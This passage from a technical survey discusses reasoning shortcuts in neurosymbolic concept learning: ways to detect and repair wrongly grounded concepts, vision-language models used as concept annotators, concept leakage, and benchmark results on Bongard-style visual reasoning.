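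Questions whose answers name a concept are probably the best protection against swapped concepts. If a system has swapped red and blue, it will answer "red" when asked the colour of a blue sphere, and be corrected. In the driving example, the answers "stop" and "go" don't name any of the concepts in the rules, so they can't reveal that the system has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light".

NS-CL also applies the same operators to every object, much like a network that classifies each digit separately, although each object's vector includes features of the whole picture. Sharing operators should still make some shortcuts less likely, such as giving one object's colour to another.

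The measured results fit this reasoning. NS-CL identifies object properties with about 99% accuracy, so shortcuts are probably rare on ordinary CLEVR scenes. Spatial relations, which no CLEVR answer names, were harder to learn. That would follow if questions prevent shortcuts mainly for the concepts their answers isolate, but relations may also be harder to see.

Two weaknesses remain. The first is that NS-CL learns to translate questions into programs while it learns concepts, so a wrong program and a wrong concept could in principle compensate for each other, as in a joint reasoning shortcut. The curriculum and the variety of scenes make this unlikely on CLEVR, but they don't rule it out on other datasets. The second is that the training data may lack some combinations of concepts. Under the formal definition in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a map that is correct on all training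 data but wrong on unseen combinations also counts as a reasoning shortcut, so a system that learns from condition A of the swapped-colours test to call grey cylinders "cubes" has a shortcut, even if it answers every question in condition A correctly.

NS-CL would also lose its protection against reasoning shortcuts if it kept its architecture but learned from less informative answers. Researchers have also studied these shortcuts on a logic task with CLEVR images, so simple, clearly separated objects are not enough to prevent them. For a car, questions as informative as those in CLEVR would have to include "What is in front of the car?" with the answer "a pedestrian". Someone would have to look at the images to supply that answer, which is the annotation work that learning from "stop" and "go" was supposed to avoid.

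## Detecting and repairing wrongly grounded concepts

A model with a reasoning shortcut still produces correct labels, so a developer has to look for the shortcut by examining the rules and the training data before training, or the concepts themselves afterwards.

### Checking a task before training

The formula for counting shortcuts requires only the rules and the combinations of concept values in the training data, but working it out by hand soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Three yes-or-no concepts have 8 combinations of values, so there are 8⁸ (about 17 million) maps from combinations to combinations. Four concepts have 16¹⁶ maps, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

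*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a program that avoids listing the maps. It represents each map as a table of zeros and ones that shows which learned concept stands for each true one. It combines the conditions on these tables into a single logical formula, and a solver estimates how many tables satisfy it. In the driving example, the table that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" satisfies the formula, but a table that turns every pedestrian into "no pedestrian" doesn't, because the car would drive on whenever there was a pedestrian but no red light. The estimate is close to the true count with high probability, but it assumes that the network processes each concept separately. A network without this restriction can have many more shortcuts.

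The program belongs to rsbench, a set of eight tasks with digits, logic puzzles and driving scenes. One task, a simplified version of CLEVR, labels two objects positive if they have the same colour and shape. A system could consistently swap "red" and "blue" without getting any of these labels wrong. For every task except the real driving dataset BDD-OIA, rsbench can also generate test images that differ from the training data, on which a shortcut may cause wrong labels. Bortolotti and colleagues tested networks with and without explicit rules and concluded that learning good concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" for both.

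Often a developer only needs to know whether any shortcut exists. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku that should have exactly one solution. Their program gives the rules to a solver, which searches for any solution other than the intended one. If there is none, the program returns "shortcut-free", which is a proof that the rules as written allow no shortcut.

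Suppose the training data contain only the digits 0 to 3, a 0 always appears with a 3, a 1 always appears with a 2, and the label is always 3. If each digit must get a different name, eight classifications fit the data. Stating that a 1 is a 1 leaves two, and also stating that a 0 is a 0 leaves only the correct one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single example proves that a shortcut exists, and it can be checked quickly. But no known method can always prove quickly that there are none, and the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Checking only whether any two concepts can be swapped is simpler, but it can miss shortcuts. For example, if the rules only require three concepts to follow one another in a cycle (0, 1, 2, then 0 again), swapping any two breaks a rule, but moving all three one step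 along the cycle breaks none.

On eight rsbench tasks, the search took about half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000 solutions. The table shows the number of shortcuts with and without the requirement that every concept have its own name. The last column shows how many concepts had to be fixed by hand, without that requirement, before only the correct solution remained.

| Task | Concepts or digits | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with distinct names | Fixed by hand |
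|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Simplified CLEVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7 |
| Kandinsky patterns | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | no repair found |

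Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the last four tasks, so the full datasets may allow fewer shortcuts. The missing repair for the synthetic driving scenes is puzzling, because fixing all 21 concepts by hand should leave only the correct solution.

Because the check requires distinct names, the verdict "shortcut-free" also rules out only shortcuts that keep concepts distinct. In the second task, the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only the correct classification fits these sums if names must be distinct, but without that requirement a network can also classify 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Neural networks can merge concepts in this way, as the driving system in the previous section did with its reasons to stop. A developer should therefore run the check without the requirement.

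### Checking a trained system

If some test images have concept annotations, the most direct check is to compare the system's concepts with those annotations, for each concept separately. An average over all concepts can hide one that is always wrong, as happened with the digit 2 in the multiplication task.

Bortolotti and colleagues also measure concept collapse, the degree to which a system merges different concepts. If there are *m* possible combinations of concept values and the system's output ever uses only *p* of them, then

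$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

The concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" have four possible combinations. An extractor that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian, a red light or both uses only two of them, "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 0.5. An extractor that swaps the two concepts uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect extractor. Yet both faulty extractors get two of the four combinations right. Collapse measures whether an extractor distinguishes the concepts, so it doesn't detect that a swap gives them the wrong names.

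Without annotations, a developer can train several systems from different random starting points and compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, all systems that fit the labels perfectly must learn the same concepts, so disagreement between such systems shows that the task has shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show the concepts are correct, because all the systems may have learned the same shortcut. This seems to have happened with the sums of three pairs of digits. The ten models trained with the Semantic Loss got nearly all the labels right but hardly any digits, and because the task has only one shortcut, they probably agreed on the wrong digits.

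### Changing the training objective

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which penalizes the network for wrong concepts on annotated examples as well as for wrong labels. This can remove every shortcut, but in the worst case only if people annotate every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the annotated combinations and get the rest wrong. Vision-language models could make annotation cheaper, but they also make mistakes.

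Choosing the right examples to annotate saves a lot of work. In the task with the digits 0 to 3, two annotations are enough to single out the correct one of eight classifications. If each question has *r* possible answers, distinguishing *n* classifications takes at least $\log_r n$ questions. Here that is $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, so one question can't be enough. In the analysis of BDD-OIA by Takemura and colleagues, by contrast, all 21 concepts needed fixing.

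#### Prototypes

Prototypes need only a few annotated examples per concept. The network turns each example into a vector, and the average of a concept's vectors is its prototype. For a new input, the probability of a concept depends on the distance *d* to its prototype, typically through the formula

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,\,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d(x,\,c')}}$$

If "pedestrian" and "red light" are the only candidates, an image at distance 1 from the "pedestrian" prototype and distance 3 from the "red light" prototype has a 0.88 probability of being classified as "pedestrian". The vector ORANGE in NS-CL works similarly, but the system learned it from answers, without anyone tying it to examples of orange things.

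Andolfi and Giunchiglia applied this idea to reasoning shortcuts in 2025. Marconato and colleagues report that Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision does. The proof assumes that each concept's vectors form a separate cluster. This is plausible for handwritten digits, but less so for a concept like "road clear", which has no typical appearance. Marconato and colleagues list the method as preventing all shortcuts on digit addition, Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR scenes, but not on BDD-OIA.

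#### Reconstruction and other penalties without annotations

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts and a description of style, such as handwriting. If the system classifies both 2 and 6 as 4, the concept doesn't determine which digit to draw. The penalty therefore discourages mergers, but it has no effect on swaps. It also makes training slower and harder, and redrawing a whole street scene from a list of concepts is hardly feasible.

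In the task with sums of even or odd pairs, the even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. All four sums stay correct if the system classifies 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. If the odd digits take the even names in return, every digit is misnamed, but all ten remain distinct, so reconstruction does not reveal the error. This is the only shortcut in the table above that keeps the names distinct.

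In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried several penalties on this task. One, entropy maximisation, rewards a system for using all concept values about equally often. It requires few resources, but it doesn't guarantee that the values get the right names. The table shows the average concept scores out of 100.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
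| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept annotations | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The annotations must have covered only some of the digits, since a network trained on labels for all ten would easily recognise them. No single addition solved the problem for any system, and reconstruction alone reduced the label score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. Combining annotations with entropy maximisation worked well for two of the three systems, presumably because the annotations fixed some digits and the entropy term stopped the system from labelling every image as one of those few.

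On BDD-OIA, entropy maximisation raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without making its label predictions worse, but this was still far below the 60.5 it reached with concept annotations. Combining entropy maximisation with concept annotations gave 61.7.

Other penalties have similar gaps. Contrastive learning trains a network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Like reconstruction, it prevents mergers but not swaps. The alterations must also leave the correct concepts unchanged, and turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. Smoothing prevents the network from being certain of any concept, which excludes deterministic shortcuts but still allows a half-and-half mixture of "pedestrian" and "red light". It also works against concept supervision, which rewards certainty. Choosing the closest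 consistent concepts, as abductive learning does, can lower the risk of a shortcut, but only if the measure of closeness suits the task.

### Adding rules or tasks

Adding a rule can remove an ambiguity without annotating images. In the driving example, one could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, the system can no longer output "red light" as its reason to stop, provided it recognises the green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes and someone notices which rule is missing. It does not help with addition, because the rules of arithmetic are already complete.

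Training on a second task that uses the same concepts has the same effect as adding that task's rules. For example, the digit pairs (4, 5), (3, 2) and (5, 3) have sums of 9, 5 and 8. If the network classifies each image separately, six classifications give the right sums. The table lists all six with the products they imply.

| 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes | 4 × 5 | 3 × 2 | 5 × 3 |
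|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The correct products are 20, 6 and 15. Only the third row gives all three, so training on sums and products together leaves no shortcut.

The third pair is necessary because swapping 4 and 5, or 3 and 2, changes neither their sum nor their product. With only the first two pairs, 60 classifications fit the sums and four of these also fit the products, but only one is correct. Marconato and colleagues give this example without the third pair, yet state that the sum and product determine every digit.

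The method worked in experiments on digits. The one shortcut for the sums of three digit pairs classifies both 0 and 2 as 1, which would make the product of 0 and 2 equal to 1 instead of 0. When Marconato and colleagues trained on sums and products together, concept scores rose from 0.0 to 99.8 for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, and to 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks.

The second task needs its own labels, and it helps only if the wrong concepts lead to wrong answers on it. If the task is only to say whether the first digit is larger than the second, a model that classifies 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still answers correctly for the first two pairs. For the car, the ambulance's emergency rule would be a useful second task, because a red light and a pedestrian require different actions under that rule. But the car's developers would have to think of using this rule before the car's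 concepts were used in the ambulance.

#### How much a system gains from more rules

Training can fail even when a task has no shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) represents logical rules as a matrix of numbers in which each entry refers to one statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". If the network's outputs break a rule, training directly corrects the ones responsible.

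The experiment started with four sums of the digits 0 to 4, which allow two shortcuts, and then added more sums. With four sums, the system classified 41.1% of digits correctly. This is about the share of 0s and 1s, so it probably got these right and every 2, 3 and 4 wrong, as both shortcuts would. Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, rules out both shortcuts, but accuracy rose only to 68.3%. With seven sums it reached 99.5%. NeurASP, an older system that uses a logic solver during training, did at least as well with four and five sums and nearly as well with seven. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. Since no shortcut remained after the fifth sum, DeepProbLog must have failed to fit the sums as well, and different training settings might have helped.

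How the rules were written also made a large difference. The matrix system's rules, as printed in the paper, state that the digits are 2 and 3 when the sum is 5, which is close to concept supervision. With five sums, NeurASP reached 97.4% when its rules named the digit pairs this way, but only 41.1% when they contained just the arithmetic.

In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. A system can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s if it never classifies a turned image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the Semantic Loss recognised no 6s, while the matrix system recognised 92.3% and DeepStochLog, which is related to DeepProbLog, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, the two better systems recognised only 42.4% and 56.6%. The matrix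 method therefore helps with both problems, but the evidence for it comes only from digits.

### Processing objects separately

Another approach is to limit what the network can learn. If one function classifies each object separately, the system can't swap the left and right digits or attribute one object's colour to another. This change reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero on digit addition and on XOR of three bits. It requires no concept annotations, and the network needs fewer training examples because all objects share the same function.

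Processing each object separately works only if the input consists of separable objects. In street scenes, someone has to draw boxes around the objects, or a detector has to find them and will make mistakes. Separate processing also does not prevent shortcuts in which the model gives every object of a kind the same wrong name, as in the experiment with even and odd digits.

If a system has only swapped concepts, people can fix this after training by comparing the concepts with only a few annotated examples and renaming them. For example, if the system always outputs "8" for a 4, people can exchange the names. Renaming doesn't work if the system outputs "6" for both a 4 and a 9, because the output no longer distinguishes them. Preventing a system from merging concepts is therefore useful even when the concepts still get the wrong names.

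The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues lists no strategy that prevents all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Concept supervision, prototypes, abductive learning and entropy maximisation have failed to do so, and the overview marks the other six strategies, including extra rules, joint tasks and separate processing, as untested there. The successes it lists on simple images also need some caution, because it lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts in digit addition, but reconstruction alone brought no improvement in the 2023 experiment with even and odd digits.

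These remedies apply to systems with rules written by people. Nobody knows a reliable remedy for joint shortcuts in systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts.

### Making a system uncertain about ambiguous concepts

When nobody can remove a shortcut, the system can at least indicate which concepts the shortcut affects. A system that can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because both require stopping, should give each a probability of about 50% while remaining confident about green lights and the decision to stop.

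Most systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty because they predict each concept independently. For example, if two images show a 1 and a 0, their XOR is 1 under both the correct reading (1, 0) and the swapped reading (0, 1), so each reading should get 50%. But a system that independently gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1 also assigns 25% each to (1, 1) and (0, 0), which have the wrong label. Training the system to predict the label therefore pushes it towards certainty in one reading, whether or not that reading is correct.

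BEARS, published in 2024 by some of the same researchers, uses several concept extractors, typically five to ten. Each is trained to fit the labels and to differ from the others. In a picture with a pedestrian, one extractor may output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Averaging their outputs leaves both concepts uncertain, but the car still stops because the rules require it to stop for either one. If the rules allow green lights to be interpreted only as "green light", all the extractors output that concept for them.

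BEARS takes more computation because it requires several extractors, and it can detect only shortcuts that at least one of them has learned. NeSyDM (van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a single diffusion model. It starts with all concept values hidden and fills them in step by step, so a later value can depend on an earlier one. For the two images above, it could first choose 1 or 0 for the first image and then give the second image the other value. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in how accurate its concepts are on unfamiliar data.

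Neither method repairs the concepts. A passenger would learn that the car's explanation "I stopped for a red light" is unreliable, but not what the car stopped for. Developers benefit most, because they can see that an extractor's concept of a pedestrian is ambiguous before reusing the extractor in an ambulance. They can also ask people to annotate only the most uncertain concepts. In experiments with BEARS, this took fewer annotations than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's confidence.

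## Whether vision-language models can supply the concepts

Concept annotations prevent many reasoning shortcuts, but they require a lot of human work. Vision-language models, which have learned from enormous numbers of pictures and captions, could take over this work by naming the concepts a system should use, labeling training images with those concepts, or answering the question directly, without an explicit program.

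Knab and colleagues call the first two tasks "semantics" and "grounding". Most papers treat them as one, but a sensible list of names doesn't guarantee that a detector finds the right things. If vision-language models did the third task well enough, there would be little need for concept learners, at least for getting answers.

### From a list of names to a bottleneck

Most of the evidence on naming and labelling comes from concept bottleneck models for tasks without concept annotations. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compare three designs: the label-free bottleneck, LaBo (short for "language in a bottle") and the vision-language-guided bottleneck, or VLG. The full procedure has four steps:

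1. A large language model receives the names of the classes, such as bird species, and lists features that would help to recognise each one. The designers filter the list.
2. A vision-language model scores every training image for every feature. The label-free bottleneck and LaBo use CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and that of a phrase such as "a red breast". VLG uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and returns boxes around matching regions.
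3. A new network learns to predict these scores or labels from the image. VLG can also train on cut-outs of the boxes, which makes a concept depend less on the background. LaBo skips this step and uses CLIP's scores directly.
4. A linear layer learns to compute the label from the concept values.

CLIP's scoring formula is similar to the one NS-CL uses for ORANGE, but CLIP computes the concept's vector from a phrase instead of learning it from answers to questions. Anyone who can describe a concept can therefore add it without collecting examples.

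The linear layer gives each class *y* a score, where $c_j$ is the value of concept *j* and $w_{y,j}$ is a learned weight:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_j w_{y,j}\, c_j$$

Training sets the weights to predict the label as well as possible. A concept value that improves the prediction gets a large weight whether or not it matches the concept's name.

Naming the concepts can go wrong before anyone labels an image. Debole and colleagues note that generated lists contain irrelevant features and features that no picture could show, and that these still affect decisions. The lists can also be long, with up to ten thousand entries for the bird task. When they restricted all three designs to 112 expert-chosen attributes, label scores fell below the published ones. They suspect that a longer list lets more information about the label through, since other researchers have raised label accuracy by adding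 meaningless concepts.

A poor list of concepts also limits what people can correct. In a synthetic decision-support task, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting well-chosen concepts made most models more accurate, but correcting automatically generated ones could make them less accurate.

One alternative is to start from what a network has already learned. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis et al. (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained classifier. A multimodal language model then names these features and annotates some of the images. De Santis et al. report better concept predictions than those of earlier bottlenecks. The concepts correspond to something the classifier can detect, but the language model still has to name them correctly.

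### How accurate the machine-made concepts are

Debole and colleagues tested labelling separately from naming by giving the vision-language models the experts' concept lists and comparing the resulting annotations with the experts'. Besides the birds, they used Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes) and CelebA (celebrity photographs with attributes such as hair colour). The third annotator, LLaVA, is a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about an image.

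The table gives precision (the share of positive annotations that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found) in per cent. The F1 score combines the two.

| | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 32 / 30 | 18 / 64 | 13 / 13 |
| CelebA | 58 / 65 | 56 / 54 | 69 / 67 |
| Birds | 53 / 58 | 97 / 90 | 92 / 66 |

Grounding DINO annotates birds almost as well as an expert but is nearly useless on Shapes3d. A concept in Shapes3d applies to about 14% of images on average, so LLaVA's precision of 13% is what one would expect from guessing. The training data of all three models surely included the words "red" and "sphere", but Debole and colleagues suggest that Shapes3d's artificial pictures are too unlike the pictures in that data. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will annotate a new domain well just because it annotated another well or because the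 concepts are simple.

These annotators are also small, older models. Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better, but point out that designers of concept bottleneck models seldom use them because of the computing power they need.

#### Good labels from bad concepts

A follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), tested the finished bottlenecks on the same three datasets and on photographs of skin lesions. The labels to predict were the person's gender in CelebA, the bird's species, whether a Shapes3d scene contained a red pill, and whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the label and then for the concepts, out of 100. The last column shows results for a method that adds a small number of expert annotations.

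| | All images annotated by experts | Label-free | LaBo | VLG | 340 images annotated by experts, plus CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 99 / 99 | 96 / 57 | 76 / 56 | 49 / 54 | 99 / 91 |
| CelebA | 96 / 77 | 99 / 58 | 98 / 55 | 98 / 54 | 98 / 69 |
| Birds | 69 / 86 | 67 / 48 | 27 / 56 | 60 / 79 | 80 / 82 |
| Skin lesions | 68 / 65 | 51 / 42 | 57 / 42 | 43 / 42 | 67 / 67 |

Even these low concept scores overstate how good the concepts are. They average the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent", so on Shapes3d a system that marked every concept as absent would still score just under 50. Compared with that baseline, the label-free bottleneck's concepts capture very little about the objects in Shapes3d, yet it finds the red pill almost every time. On CelebA, all three machine-annotated designs predict the label better than the model with expert annotations, although their concepts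 are much worse.

The journal article reports the same pattern with a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing normally scores 0.5. It gives LaBo 0.25 on birds, while the follow-up gives 0.66. The two papers probably use similar names for different measures, so the follow-up's figures are safer to use.

#### Measuring leakage

Leakage is one explanation for how a model can predict labels well from bad concepts. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a value meant to detect "young" also rises when the name of a basketball team appears, because this helps the model predict "male".

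To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each number *ℓ*, they train two simple classifiers to predict the label from the first *ℓ* concepts. One receives the true values and the other receives the model's values. If the model's values lead to better predictions than the true ones, they must contain something extra. The measure adds up these advantages and rescales the result:

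$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_\ell^{\text{model}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\ 0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \big(1 - F_\ell^{\text{true}}\big)}$$

Here *F* is the classifier's F1 score. If the classifier always scored 0.6 with the true values and 0.8 with the model's values, leakage would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for the label-free bottleneck and 0.92 for VLG. It was 0.41 for the model with expert annotations, so such annotations don't prevent leakage. On birds, the three machine-annotated designs had almost no leakage. However, a model that predicts labels badly will show little leakage whatever its concepts contain, which may explain VLG's low value of 0.06 on Shapes3d.

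### Adding a few hundred expert annotations

The method in the last column of the table uses CLIP differently. Instead of asking CLIP whether an image shows "a red breast", Debole and colleagues use only its image vectors. Experts annotate a few images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process spreads their annotations to other images with similar vectors. It measures the similarity of two vectors *z* and *z′* by

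$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where training sets the scale *α* and the distance *ρ* over which annotations remain informative. Two images at distance *ρ* have 61% of the similarity of two identical ones, and at three times that distance only about 1% remains. An image far from all annotated examples therefore gets an uncertain prediction. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the experts should annotate next.

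With 340 annotated images, the method's concept score on Shapes3d rose to 91, compared with 57 for the best design without expert annotations. Those 340 images were 0.7% of the training set for Shapes3d and 7% for birds. On skin lesions, where the general models' own annotations were useless, the method matched the bottleneck trained on all the expert annotations.

The new method's concept probabilities were also much more trustworthy. Its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 even for the bottlenecks with full expert annotation.

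Language seems to contribute little to this success. Debole and colleagues repeated the experiment with DINO, a vision model that learns from images without captions, and the concept score for birds rose from 82 to 89. With DINO's vectors, a simple linear classifier trained on the same few annotations did at least as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and skin lesions. In both cases, people still supply the meaning of the concepts, and the pretrained model supplies a good measure of visual similarity, which is a much smaller role than replacing the annotators.

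The method scores 80 on bird labels, compared with 69 for the fully annotated bottleneck, although its concepts are slightly less accurate. The higher score may come from better image vectors or from leakage, which the follow-up's main comparison doesn't measure.

### Answering without explicit concepts

A sceptic could object that hand-built structure is unnecessary because general models now reason about images without it. Much of NS-CL's structure is hand-built, and a network without programs already beat LEFT on questions written by people. If a general model can look at a street and correctly explain why the car should stop, a separate pedestrian detector and a set of traffic rules may add work without any benefit.

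Bongard problems are a good test of this objection because each one requires a new concept. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred of them. Each shows six simple diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the rule that separates them, such as triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right.

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the problems to eight vision-language models. OpenAI's o1 solved the most, 43, while the best of 20 human participants solved 68. None of the models solved a problem in which the shapes were on the right in one group and on the left in the other. When given ten possible rules to choose from, o1 picked the right one for 91 problems.

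Those models are long out of date. No late-2026 model seems to have a published score on the original hundred problems, but there are results on similar tasks.

The strongest support for the objection comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's results page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the harder second version. General models can therefore work out abstract rules from a few examples. But a grid of coloured cells can be written out as numbers, so these puzzles require little of what a concept extractor does.

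Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, published a closer test in October 2026. They generated more than 100,000 problems in Bongard's format, with rules such as "more outlined than filled objects". Some of the test problems combine two rules, and both must hold. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on the task, got these results:

| Task | Familiar rules | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
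| Choose the rule from a list | 69% | 84% |
| State the rule in its own words | 21% | 5% |
| Write a program that draws scenes fitting a given rule | 85% | 83% |

"Familiar" means familiar to the small models that Xu and colleagues trained for comparison. The last row gives the share of generated scenes that were correct.

GPT-6-Sol can thus turn a stated rule into working code, but it seldom finds the rule from images. Two years earlier, o1 had a similar gap between choosing a rule and stating one, although the problems were different and the scores can't be compared directly. Specialised training didn't remove the difficulty either. The best small model stated 38% of the familiar rules but fewer than 2% of the new combinations.

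The 5% figure may be too low. A small language model judged the stated rules and agreed with people in 94% of a sample, but a judge that rejected every answer would agree with people about as often, because nearly all the answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues also compare the models only with each other, so it is unclear how well people would do on these problems.

The contrast with ARC-AGI suggests that the remaining weakness is more in extracting the relevant concepts from a picture than in reasoning with them. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion about Bongard-LOGO, another set of puzzles in this style. So the objection is right about much of the reasoning, but on current evidence general models haven't yet solved the problem of learning visual concepts.

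### Whether explicit structure still helps

Defenders of explicit concepts have two replies that would hold even if general models kept improving. People can inspect and edit explicit concepts, and a general model can be part of a structured system.

#### Inspecting and editing

A general model can also give reasons, so the first reply depends on whether those reasons produce the decision. Wüst and colleagues tested this by giving each model the correct rule and asking it to sort the diagrams one at a time. By a slightly different count, o1 had solved 44 problems, but it also sorted all twelve diagrams correctly and included the right rule when asked to suggest several on only 14 of them. In a problem about the direction of spirals, two other models answered "clockwise" for almost every diagram. A model could therefore state a correct rule it could not apply. These were 2024 models, and newer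 ones may be more consistent.

If a program makes the decision, the stated rule and the decision can't conflict in this way. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* for their own system, in which a vision-language model proposes twelve rules for each problem and writes Python programs to test them. To separate elongated from compact shapes, for example, a program calculates how close each shape is to a circle and compares the result with a threshold. The model suggests a range for the threshold, and a short automatic search finds the value that best separates the examples. If no program classifies at least 90% of the examples correctly, the system falls back on the model's reasoning in words, and the stated rule and the decision can again conflict.

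#### General models as parts

Researchers have tested the second reply more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 Bongard problems by itself and 51 as part of Langenfeld and colleagues' system, compared with a human average of 47. GPT-4o solved 24 by itself and 31 within the system. Some of these gains may come from choosing among twelve proposed rules rather than from the programs.

A separate test shows the programs' contribution more clearly, because the system received the correct rule and only had to classify new diagrams. Claude classified 83.5% correctly when it reasoned in words, 82.1% with programs alone and 86.5% with both. Programs raised accuracy on spatial rules from 74.4% to 79.2% but did worse on rules about numbers, because it is hard to write code that divides each drawing into the right parts.

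*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses the vision-language model only for perception. The model first lists objects, properties and actions that might matter for the task, then identifies which of them occur in each image. An ordinary search algorithm combines these into programs using "and", "or", "not" and counting, and keeps the program that best separates the positive from the negative images. In one task, the model used alone produced the rule "contains candles", which also fit one of the negative images, while the search found "candles and birthday cake".

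Across five datasets, this raised the average accuracy of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 57.4% to 70.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models tended to gain the most, so the benefit may shrink as general models improve. None of these measurements used a late-2026 model.

Wüst and colleagues also report that people can find shortcuts by reading the programs and reduce those shortcuts by changing the available operations. This supports the claim that explicit concepts can be edited, but the researchers were editing their own system.

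## Whether changing a concept changes the decision

Editing a program is a large correction. More often, a person would notice one wrong concept value and overwrite it. This intervention is useful only if the decision then changes in the right way.

Take a concept bottleneck model with concept values $\hat c = g(x)$ and a label predictor *f*. If someone sets the concepts in a group *S* to new values *v*, the new label is

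$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = f(v_S,\ \hat c_{\text{rest}})$$

where the remaining concepts keep their predicted values. Suppose a model predicts severe arthritis from two findings on a knee x-ray:

$$p(\text{severe}) = \sigma(2 \cdot \text{spurs} + 1.5 \cdot \text{narrowing} - 1.8)$$

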